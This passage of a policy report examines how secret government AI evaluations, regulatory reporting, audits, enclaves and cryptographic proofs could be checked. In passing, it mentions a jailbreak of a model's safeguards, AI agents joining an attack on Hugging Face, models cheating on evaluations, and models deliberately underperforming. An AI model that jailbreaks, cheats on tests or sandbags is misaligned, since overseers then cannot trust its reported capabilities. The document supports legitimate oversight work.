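Nearly everything else a reader needs can be public too, including the score, the number of attempts and the token budget. CAISI published its PortBench scores without the tasks, and OpenAI published its scores on questions about biological weapons without the questions themselves.

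Publishing a few harmless examples can help readers judge whether the tasks are fair. When a set of tasks becomes too easy, a tester can replace it and publish the old one if it contains nothing dangerous. Other researchers can then look for mistakes in the tasks and rerun the test on the same models, if those are still available. Tasks from a cyber range modelled on a real power station would never be safe to publish, however easy they became.

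## Whether a secret government evaluation can be checked

A tester can keep its tasks secret and still publish enough other information for readers to notice when a result looks odd. Under Executive Order 14409, however, both the tests and the threshold are classified, and the government has published no results.

An evaluation like this could go wrong by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model becomes a covered frontier model if it solves 60 of 100 secret tasks, and a new model would solve 62 if every task worked. But setup errors make six of the tasks impossible, so the model solves only about 58 (0.62 × 94) and escapes the review. Such mistakes are common, and AISI has found them in its own tests. Or suppose all the tasks work and the model solves 62, but an official raises the threshold to 65 as a favour to the model's developer. The public would not see the setup errors or the changed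 threshold.

### Who could notice

| Possible checker | What it can see | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | its own tests; the government's result, if officials share it | object, or leave the scheme |
| Other agencies | whatever the lead departments show them | run their own tests and object in private |
| Inspectors general | classified records and staff in their own departments | investigate and recommend changes |
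| Congress | classified briefings, mainly for the intelligence committees | issue subpoenas, cut funding, change the law |
| Courts | documents and actions that somebody sues over | order disclosure, or block unlawful action |
| Allied governments | what Washington shares; their own tests of the same model | warn Washington or publish their own results |

The developer knows the model best, so it is the most likely to spot a wrong score. But it would have no reason to complain about the six broken tasks, since the error spares it a review. Developers are therefore a poor check on tests that make models look too safe, though a useful one when tests make them look too dangerous. To object effectively, they would also need to know what the government found. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that participating companies will learn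 their own scores, but suspects that their staff without security clearances may not.

Other agencies don't have the developer's motive to keep quiet. CISA's engineers could find that the tasks the model failed were impossible to solve. CAISI could run its own tests and question why the model did so much better on them. But under the order both agencies can only advise the NSA's director, who works for the same president as their officials.

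Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own departments, and the NSA has one. They would be good at finding something like the moved threshold, because changing it would probably leave dated records. They would be less likely to find the broken tasks unless somebody with technical skill was already suspicious. Their jobs are also less secure than they used to be. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

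Congress has the strongest powers to check a secret evaluation, and some members hear secrets, as Senator Warner did when the NSA's director told him about Mythos. But they have to know what to ask. Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress.

Judges can order the government to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government has to justify withholding them, and a judge can read them in private before deciding. But judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Even a successful suit would produce only documents, which somebody would still have to check for broken tasks.

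Allied governments may be the most underrated check. In December, Britain's NCSC learned about the weakness in widely used cryptography through classified channels and publicly confirmed it. AISI could similarly notice if the US government had underestimated a model, but only if AISI could test the model itself. In September the White House tried to make AISI wait for access, but later changed its mind.

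### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI was the obvious source of a public second opinion on the NSA's findings. But on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

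According to the Journal, the instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. If misuse was the worry, stopping every report went further than necessary, because CAISI could have removed the dangerous details and published the scores.

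CAISI would apparently keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, so officials could still compare its results with the NSA's, but the public couldn't.

Some publication resumed that summer, including the assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) says GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so the report can't have come out before then. NIST has since posted advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and an item about another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

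In the most recent publication, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026), NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

CAISI has published reports on Chinese models, but none of its publications since June assesses a new American model, the kind the NSA is supposed to test. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, therefore overstates the change when it says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Senator Budd had asked for publication to resume in June, and in August Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

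CAISI is also in a weak position to contradict anyone. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

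Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre attention and money. Both may be right, but a better-funded CAISI that answered to the White House would still be a poor check on a White House programme.

### A lawsuit over seven pages

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as a drift towards authoritarian government in America, has gone to court to obtain the rules of the new scheme. It didn't ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

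On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the complete text of the voluntary framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved. It also sought records on GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, which had launched in July.

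The group wanted a fast answer because companies release new models every few weeks. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the Treasury and the export bureau didn't respond to the request for faster processing within the ten days the law allows. The group sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed with the complaint, asked the court to order faster processing.

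The complaint contrasts the government's silence with the response to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that the people now trying to prevent a repeat can't know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. This is a good argument for publishing at least the subjects the review covers.

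*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish its AI framework. The science office sent Protect Democracy 132 pages that month, but blacked out nearly everything. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in those pages except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

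In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

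The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, written for all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index of the withheld records:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
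| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The government said that it couldn't release any part of the 60 pages separately.

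The claim that the seven-page framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what officials did in August. One implied to Axios that it was unclassified. The next day, officials went through it with several companies, which would have been lawful with a classified document only if everyone in the room had the right clearance. Perhaps a few passages are classified, or the official was speaking loosely. The government may also have classified the document later, which its rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested it.

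Exemption 5 also seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials have shown to outsiders, although the protection for presidential communications is broader than the one for ordinary deliberations. The government has a better reason for withholding the partners' names, because it derived them from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted, and a company may not want its rivals to know its customers.

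Even so, the index discloses more than the 132 blacked-out pages did. It shows that the government was approving partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, more than a month before it finished the framework, and was still approving them in mid-September. The only record it lists on legal authority is a draft written before Trump signed the order. It lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

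Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If Protect Democracy wins, outsiders could check whether officials follow their own procedure, but they still couldn't check a model's score.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

The government's best-known action on a finding that outsiders couldn't see predated the framework and concerned models that Anthropic had already released. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his company's researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The officials thought this might let users get help with cyberattacks. The White House acted quickly, the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS News Hour report by Sy and Hudgins.

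That day the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and the models went offline worldwide within 90 minutes. The controls restricted only foreign access, but Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users. Protect Democracy says the government had never used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

The finding was about safeguards, so it was not strictly a capability evaluation. The public learned that Amazon had found a way around them, but very little about what its researchers then got the model to do. Anthropic replied that other models, including some open-source ones, could do the same things.

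Many of the cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic and thought the government had overreacted, according to Ramkumar. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the action had taken the best models away from defenders. These critics, who did not necessarily dispute that Amazon's method worked, argued that blocking Fable 5 would achieve little if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The government has published nothing that would let anyone test that claim.

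Outsiders could normally have tried to break through the safeguards themselves, because Fable 5 was a public product. The directive took it offline, which removed the easiest way to check whether the directive was justified.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. The government first restored Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, without publishing their names or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June. They had lasted eighteen days, which is a long time for a business that has built its software around a model and less time than a lawsuit usually takes.

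The outcome doesn't settle who was right. The government worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned, so perhaps they fixed a serious problem. Or perhaps the problem was never serious and officials backed down. Outsiders have no way to tell which explanation is right, though the answer should greatly affect how people react to the next such directive.

There was a case for secrecy on 12 June, because publishing a working jailbreak while the model was online would have invited people to use it. That case was much weaker by the end of the month. Officials could have published a short account of what the model had done and what had changed, without including the prompts used in the jailbreak.

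### One official who sets the threshold and applies it

Anthropic could at least see that the Commerce Department had acted. The executive order's critics worry more about decisions by the director of the NSA that nobody outside the government will hear about.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that if the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, there is nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. It wants outside assessors with security clearances to catch them. The director must consult other officials, but they don't have to agree with the decision.

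Combining the two jobs isn't unusual. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold and decided that Astra had met it, and public agencies often write standards and then enforce them. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she points out that when the government judges medicines or vehicles, it publishes criteria, invites comments or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Combining the jobs is much more troubling when the threshold is secret, because the official can change it after seeing a result and outsiders won't know.

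The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low, because it wants access to every model and designating a model can give the government early access. Developers would have reason to object to a low threshold, so they are a better check against this danger than against a test that misses a capability.

A simple reform would let the NSA set the threshold and CISA decide whether a model meets it. This would make honest mistakes easier to catch and wouldn't require publishing anything. It would do little about political pressure, because CISA is part of the same administration.

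### Whether some companies get better treatment

Designation can delay a release, and early access to a powerful model is valuable to the companies that get it. Officials could use either to reward a friend or punish an enemy.

Protect Democracy's request cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes. The group worries that donations could affect how the government treats AI companies. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how it could use their technology. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began only a few months before the export controls.

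*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI only to limit its preview of GPT-5.6, which reached the public on 9 July. That was easier for OpenAI than withdrawing a product from paying customers with 90 minutes' notice would have been.

An innocent explanation for the difference is that GPT-5.6 wasn't yet on general sale, so the government could negotiate, whereas anyone could use the method Amazon had found on Fable 5. Amazon had mixed interests, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. None of this is evidence that officials picked a favourite, and two cases are too few to show a pattern.

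The emails about trusted partners might reveal more. If the names came from the AI companies' own customer lists, officials may mostly have been approving the companies' choices, though they could still have removed names. An auditor would check for favouritism by comparing the customers that officials approved with those they rejected, and an inspector general could do this without publishing any names.

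### How good the existing protections are

Defenders of the order can point out that developers don't have to take part. A company that thinks the NSA's test is unfair can refuse it, which should encourage the agency to run the test well. But a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse.

The right to refuse also doesn't protect a hospital that relies on the government to identify dangerous models. If a dangerous model passed because of the six broken tasks, its developer would have no reason to object, and the hospital would never know.

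Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary scheme with mandatory NSA reviews backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That would stop companies from avoiding the test, but they would then need a proper way to appeal.

Defenders can also reply that secret programmes have overseers with clearances, who sometimes find serious problems. The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, which a secret court supervised, partly supports this. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been breaking the court's rules for more than two years by checking incoming records against thousands of phone numbers that didn't meet the required standard. The judge then restricted the NSA's access to the records.

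But the court found out only because the government reported the violation. The public found out in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a freedom of information lawsuit. An error in testing an AI model would have to be discovered much faster for the discovery to be useful, because the model would probably be obsolete within two years.

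## Arrangements that disclose to some people and not to others

Under several laws and proposals, a regulator, an auditor or an expert with a security clearance gets the full findings of an AI evaluation, and everyone else gets a shorter version. Similarly, the court that supervised the NSA's collection of phone records could read what the public couldn't, but it relied on the agency to report its own mistakes. The public can trust the shorter version of an evaluation only if someone who has read the full one would notice if the shorter one were misleading and be free to object. METR filled this role when it reviewed evidence that Anthropic had withheld, but it could do so only because Anthropic allowed it.

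Suppose a company tries its new model twice on a cyber range. The model fails both times, and the system card says that it "did not complete the range". This is true, but two failures are weak evidence that the model can't complete the range, so readers would need to know how many times the company tried. The arrangements differ in who would find out that there were only two attempts.

### Full reports for regulators

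The EU's Code of Practice requires the most detailed filing. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must send the AI Office a Model Report on each general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The report must always cover four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks.

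The company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also has to provide at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples must be chosen at random, so the company can't pick flattering ones. If the model cheated in a fifth of its runs, five samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.8⁵). If it cheated in one run in fifty, the chance would be only 10%.

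The AI Office should therefore learn about the two attempts. A company may redact its report only where national security law requires it to. That exception could matter for American models, because a developer couldn't pass on test results that the NSA had classified.

The public gets much less. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so it could leave out the number of attempts.

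The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show its compliance in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outsider can conclude that European officials have the information they need to catch a misleading claim. The AI Office's silence about a report is weaker evidence that the report is sound, because it might also mean that nobody had time to read it closely.

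Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The state doesn't receive a fuller version. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

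California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that "did not complete the range" was misleading. But someone would first have to find out about the second-rate test, and the law assigns no one to check for such tests.

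Its definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap on cyber capabilities. It includes helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it doesn't include helping a human hacker. A developer could therefore leave much of what Mythos Preview and Astra can do out of the required summaries, though both companies published a good deal about it.

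New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought its rules on publication and redaction close to California's. It is stricter than California's law in some other ways. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and repeat offenders will face fines of up to $3 million.

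CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that match what companies already do became law. This helps explain why the American laws change little about what outsiders learn before a release. They require companies to publish the system cards they already published voluntarily, and make it riskier to lie in them.

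### Compulsory audits under the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would send someone to look. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also do everything required of those below:

| Developer | Size | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a report on each new model |
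| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | have an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | have a licensed verifier assess it continuously |

The annual auditor could be any competent organisation with no financial interest in the developer. The developer would choose and pay it, but couldn't make the payment depend on the result. The audit would mostly check whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

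The verifier has a harder job, because it would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and precautions are good enough. It would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree widely about that. A very useful model could pass with a fairly large risk, so a favourable report wouldn't necessarily mean the verifier thought the model was safe.

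Verifiers would be entitled to access the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, so they could discover that it had tried the range only twice. They would have to describe any important limits on their access and certify that each report omits nothing material. At least every six months, they would send a report to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before officials read them.

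The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It could redact material only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or privacy, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original.

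An ordinary reader couldn't demand such a review. The bill also exempts the reports held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, so a group like Protect Democracy couldn't sue to get them. It is unclear how much the states would see. Under one clause, participating attorneys general would get the redacted copy, but under another they could receive the verifier's reports, apparently in full.

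If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the verifier must submit a supplementary report within seven days. This is a good rule, since Mythos Preview improved a lot within weeks. But the clause on publication covers only the regular reports, so the public could rely for months on a finding that the verifier had already withdrawn.

The company could also delay publishing its own report on a new model if it released the model confidentially for security reasons, for instance to a few trusted partners. It could send the report to the Under Secretary and postpone publication until a wider release. When the company published the report, it would be illegal to knowingly give a "false impression" of the test results. This rule would work better against the two-attempt claim than a ban on false statements, because the claim is literally true.

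Verifiers would have some reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Perhaps nobody would take the job without some protection, but this is a lot for a firm that the developer is paying.

The bill would also change what the government must disclose when it restricts a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could demand a hearing, and Congress would get a copy of the order. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 without a public explanation that outsiders could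 check.

In exchange, states would lose much of their power to regulate frontier safety. The summary says the bill is meant to override laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its restrictions on the states to three years. The exchange is probably good for outsiders, because the federal bill would require most of what California does and adds the auditors. It also covers help in developing a cyber weapon, which SB 53 leaves out.

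But the FRONTIER Act isn't law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July and that two House committees received it the same day. It listed no further action as of 9 September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models during tests, after the attack on Hugging Face. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

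OpenAI supports parts of the measure. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI already has four outside organisations working on its premises, so the requirement would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that has none.

The Senate may take a different approach. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed continuous testing by government and private testers, using standards written by NIST. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who thought government experts would suit tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, and private testers would suit tests of whether agents deceive their operators. The proposal, which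 has no legislative text yet, would also require developers to disclose risks publicly. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, has said he would like a role for "independent judges".

### Assessors with security clearances

A private verifier couldn't do much about the NSA's benchmark because it had no access to the benchmark. On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to bring in outsiders who would have access. The Defense Department would appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government. Liu suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

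They already have secure buildings, experience in cybersecurity and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which an outside assessor examines the service and officials decide whether to accept it.

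Such an assessor would be good at catching honest mistakes. If a set of 100 tasks included six impossible ones, a second team of engineers would probably discover this when they tried to solve them. The assessor might also notice that somebody had moved the threshold, if it had kept a copy of the old one.

A centre that is independent of the companies may still depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centres, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre might hesitate to embarrass the agency that renews its contract. Giving the work to a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would reduce this risk.

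Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, facilities and staff. If ten specialists, each costing $400,000 a year including overheads, spent a month on each model, the expense would be about $330,000 per model. Assessing ten models a year would cost a third of CAISI's budget, but very little compared with what developers spend on training them.

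Time may be the bigger problem. The government has up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, and an assessor that started after the NSA had finished would have only the rest of that period. It would be better for the two to work at the same time.

The public would learn almost nothing directly from this arrangement. FedRAMP's security requirements are public, and anyone can look up which services have passed. With a classified benchmark, people would know at most that a second group of experts had reviewed the decision. The public would learn more if the assessor could publish how many decisions it reviewed each year and how many it disagreed with, and these numbers would not help an attacker.

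Liu would make only the criteria for becoming a trusted partner fully public. NIST would publish them after consulting the NSA and CISA, and they would be based on what an organisation does. A power company whose application failed could then at least compare itself with the criteria.

### A secret test on a secret model

All these arrangements rely on people to keep secrets and report honestly. Computer scientists have been working on ways to rely on people less.

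Suppose a tester has secret tasks and a developer has a secret model. The developer won't hand over the model, because the tester might leak it. The tester won't hand over the tasks, because the developer might train on them. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It could run the test as follows:

1. The tester and the developer agree on a program that loads the model, gives it the tasks, marks the answers and outputs only a score. Both read the code.
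2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip calculates a hash of it, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program would produce a completely different hash.
3. The chip signs a statement that a program with this hash is running in a genuine enclave. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The two sides check the signature, and check that the hash matches the code they read.
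4. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the tasks, in such a way that only the enclave can decrypt them. Each sends its files in.
5. The program hashes the model and the tasks, runs the test and marks the answers.
6. The enclave releases a signed certificate with the score, the settings, and the hashes of the program, the model and the tasks. It then erases everything else.

This arrangement hides the tasks from the developer and the model from the tester. Anyone else can check the signature and conclude that the model with a particular fingerprint got this score on the tasks with a particular fingerprint. If the settings include the number of attempts, the developer can't hide repeated attempts.

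Both sides have to read the program carefully. A dishonest tester could write one that leaks part of the model through the later decimal places of the score, so the program should round the score.

Pilots have shown the idea works on a small scale. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried it with Anthropic and AISI, using an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave.

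The extra computing cost is small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the H100's protected mode slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by almost nothing for large models. At 7%, a $168 run like GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy would cost about $12 more. Engineers' time would probably cost far more. The largest models run on many chips at once, and all of those chips would have to be protected. A cyber range would need its entire simulated network inside the enclave or securely connected to it.

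The method also depends on the chip being secure. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could forge certificates, including ones for Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine. This makes the method seriously weak if the machine is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has the most to gain from a forged score. Keeping the machine in a guarded room at a neutral site would solve much of the problem, but it would bring back some of the trust in people that the enclave was supposed to replace.

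### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, and this commitment works like the hash. The developer then runs the model on the test and produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, which is why cryptographers call it a "zero-knowledge" proof.

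Someone can check a calculation without repeating it, and a simple method for doing so goes back to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a cheat claims that the last number is 51.

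After the cheat has committed to this answer, the checker picks two random numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying *B* by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying *A* by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying the cheat's answer by (1, 2) gives (63, 145). The two results would match if the answer were correct, so the checker knows it is wrong. A cheat could get lucky, because (1, 0) would have missed this error, but with large random numbers the chance is negligible.

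Multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while checking the result this way takes 75 million. Modern proof systems extend the idea to every step of a model's calculation and add commitments so that the checker never sees the matrices.

A proof is easy to check, but producing one takes the developer much longer than running the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, a system that could prove in under 15 minutes that one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. A modern AI chip should take less than a second to do the same calculation without the proof.

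AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. If each 15-minute proof covered about 2,000 tokens, proving a whole attempt would take one chip about 1.4 years. Many chips could share the work, which would cost roughly $25,000 at $2 per chip per hour. This is a crude estimate for a model far smaller than today's best, and proof methods have probably improved since 2024. But it suggests that proofs are more practical for a short set of questions than for a long cyberattack.

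A proof also protects only the developer's secrets, because the developer has to see the tester's tasks to run the model on them. The tester can use each set of secret tasks only once, since it then has to assume that the next model might have been trained on them. An enclave is better for a tester that wants to reuse its tasks.

The cheapest useful cryptographic measure would be for the NSA to publish, before testing begins, a hash of the document that contains its secret threshold. This doesn't require running a model. If an official later raised the threshold from 60 tasks to 65, the new document's hash wouldn't match the published one. An inspector general or a judge with access to the document could discover the change in seconds, and could tell the public whether the hashes matched without revealing the number. The document should also contain a long random string, so that nobody could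 find the threshold by hashing the same document with every number from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. Publishing the hash would remove one of the main reasons to worry about having the same official set and apply the threshold.

### What a signed score leaves out

These methods can prove that a certain test was run on a certain model, but not that the test was any good. A genuine certificate could show that a model failed a set of tasks even if the tasks didn't resemble real attacks, or if six of them were impossible to solve and nobody had noticed.

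Enclaves also cannot prove that the tester tried hard enough. The certificate may list the prompts, tools and token budget, but an expert still has to judge whether a determined attacker would do better with different ones. Running the test in an enclave doesn't stop a model from deliberately underperforming either.

Releasing only a score can make some errors harder to find. Testers catch cheating by reading what the model did, and nobody can do that if the enclave erases the transcripts. The program could count refusals, or have another model look for cheating and report a total, but both sides would have to trust that model. A better compromise would be for the enclave to keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts that could be opened only if the tester and the developer both agreed or a court ordered it.

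Finally, the certificate applies to one exact version of the model. Customers can't see the weights of a closed model, so they can't tell whether the version they are using has the same hash. A company could therefore get a favorable certificate for one model and sell another. To prevent this, the developer could run its public service in enclaves as well, or let an auditor compare the certified version with the one customers use.

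An auditor and an enclave would work better together than either would alone, because the enclave could show that nobody had altered the score and the auditor could judge whether the score was a valid measure of the model's capabilities.

The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended:

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What the regulator learns | What the tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
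| Full publication | methods, results and any tasks that are safe to release | the same as the public | whatever its access to the model allows |
| Developer-only reporting | what the developer chooses to publish | the same, unless the developer volunteers more | everything, because the developer is the tester |
| Classified testing | perhaps not even that a test took place | the full results, if it is one of the agencies involved | the full results, but only as much about the model as the developer provides |
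| Report to a regulator | a summary with some details removed | in the EU, a nearly complete report; in California, mostly the public version, plus confidential summaries about internal use | everything, if the developer runs the tests |
| Compulsory audit under the FRONTIER Act | a summary and a redacted report, but not necessarily later corrections | the verifier's full report, and the supporting evidence on request | unredacted records, and access to staff and systems |
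| Cleared assessor | the criteria for trusted partners, and perhaps that an assessor took part | the NSA's results and a second opinion | the classified tasks, threshold and results |
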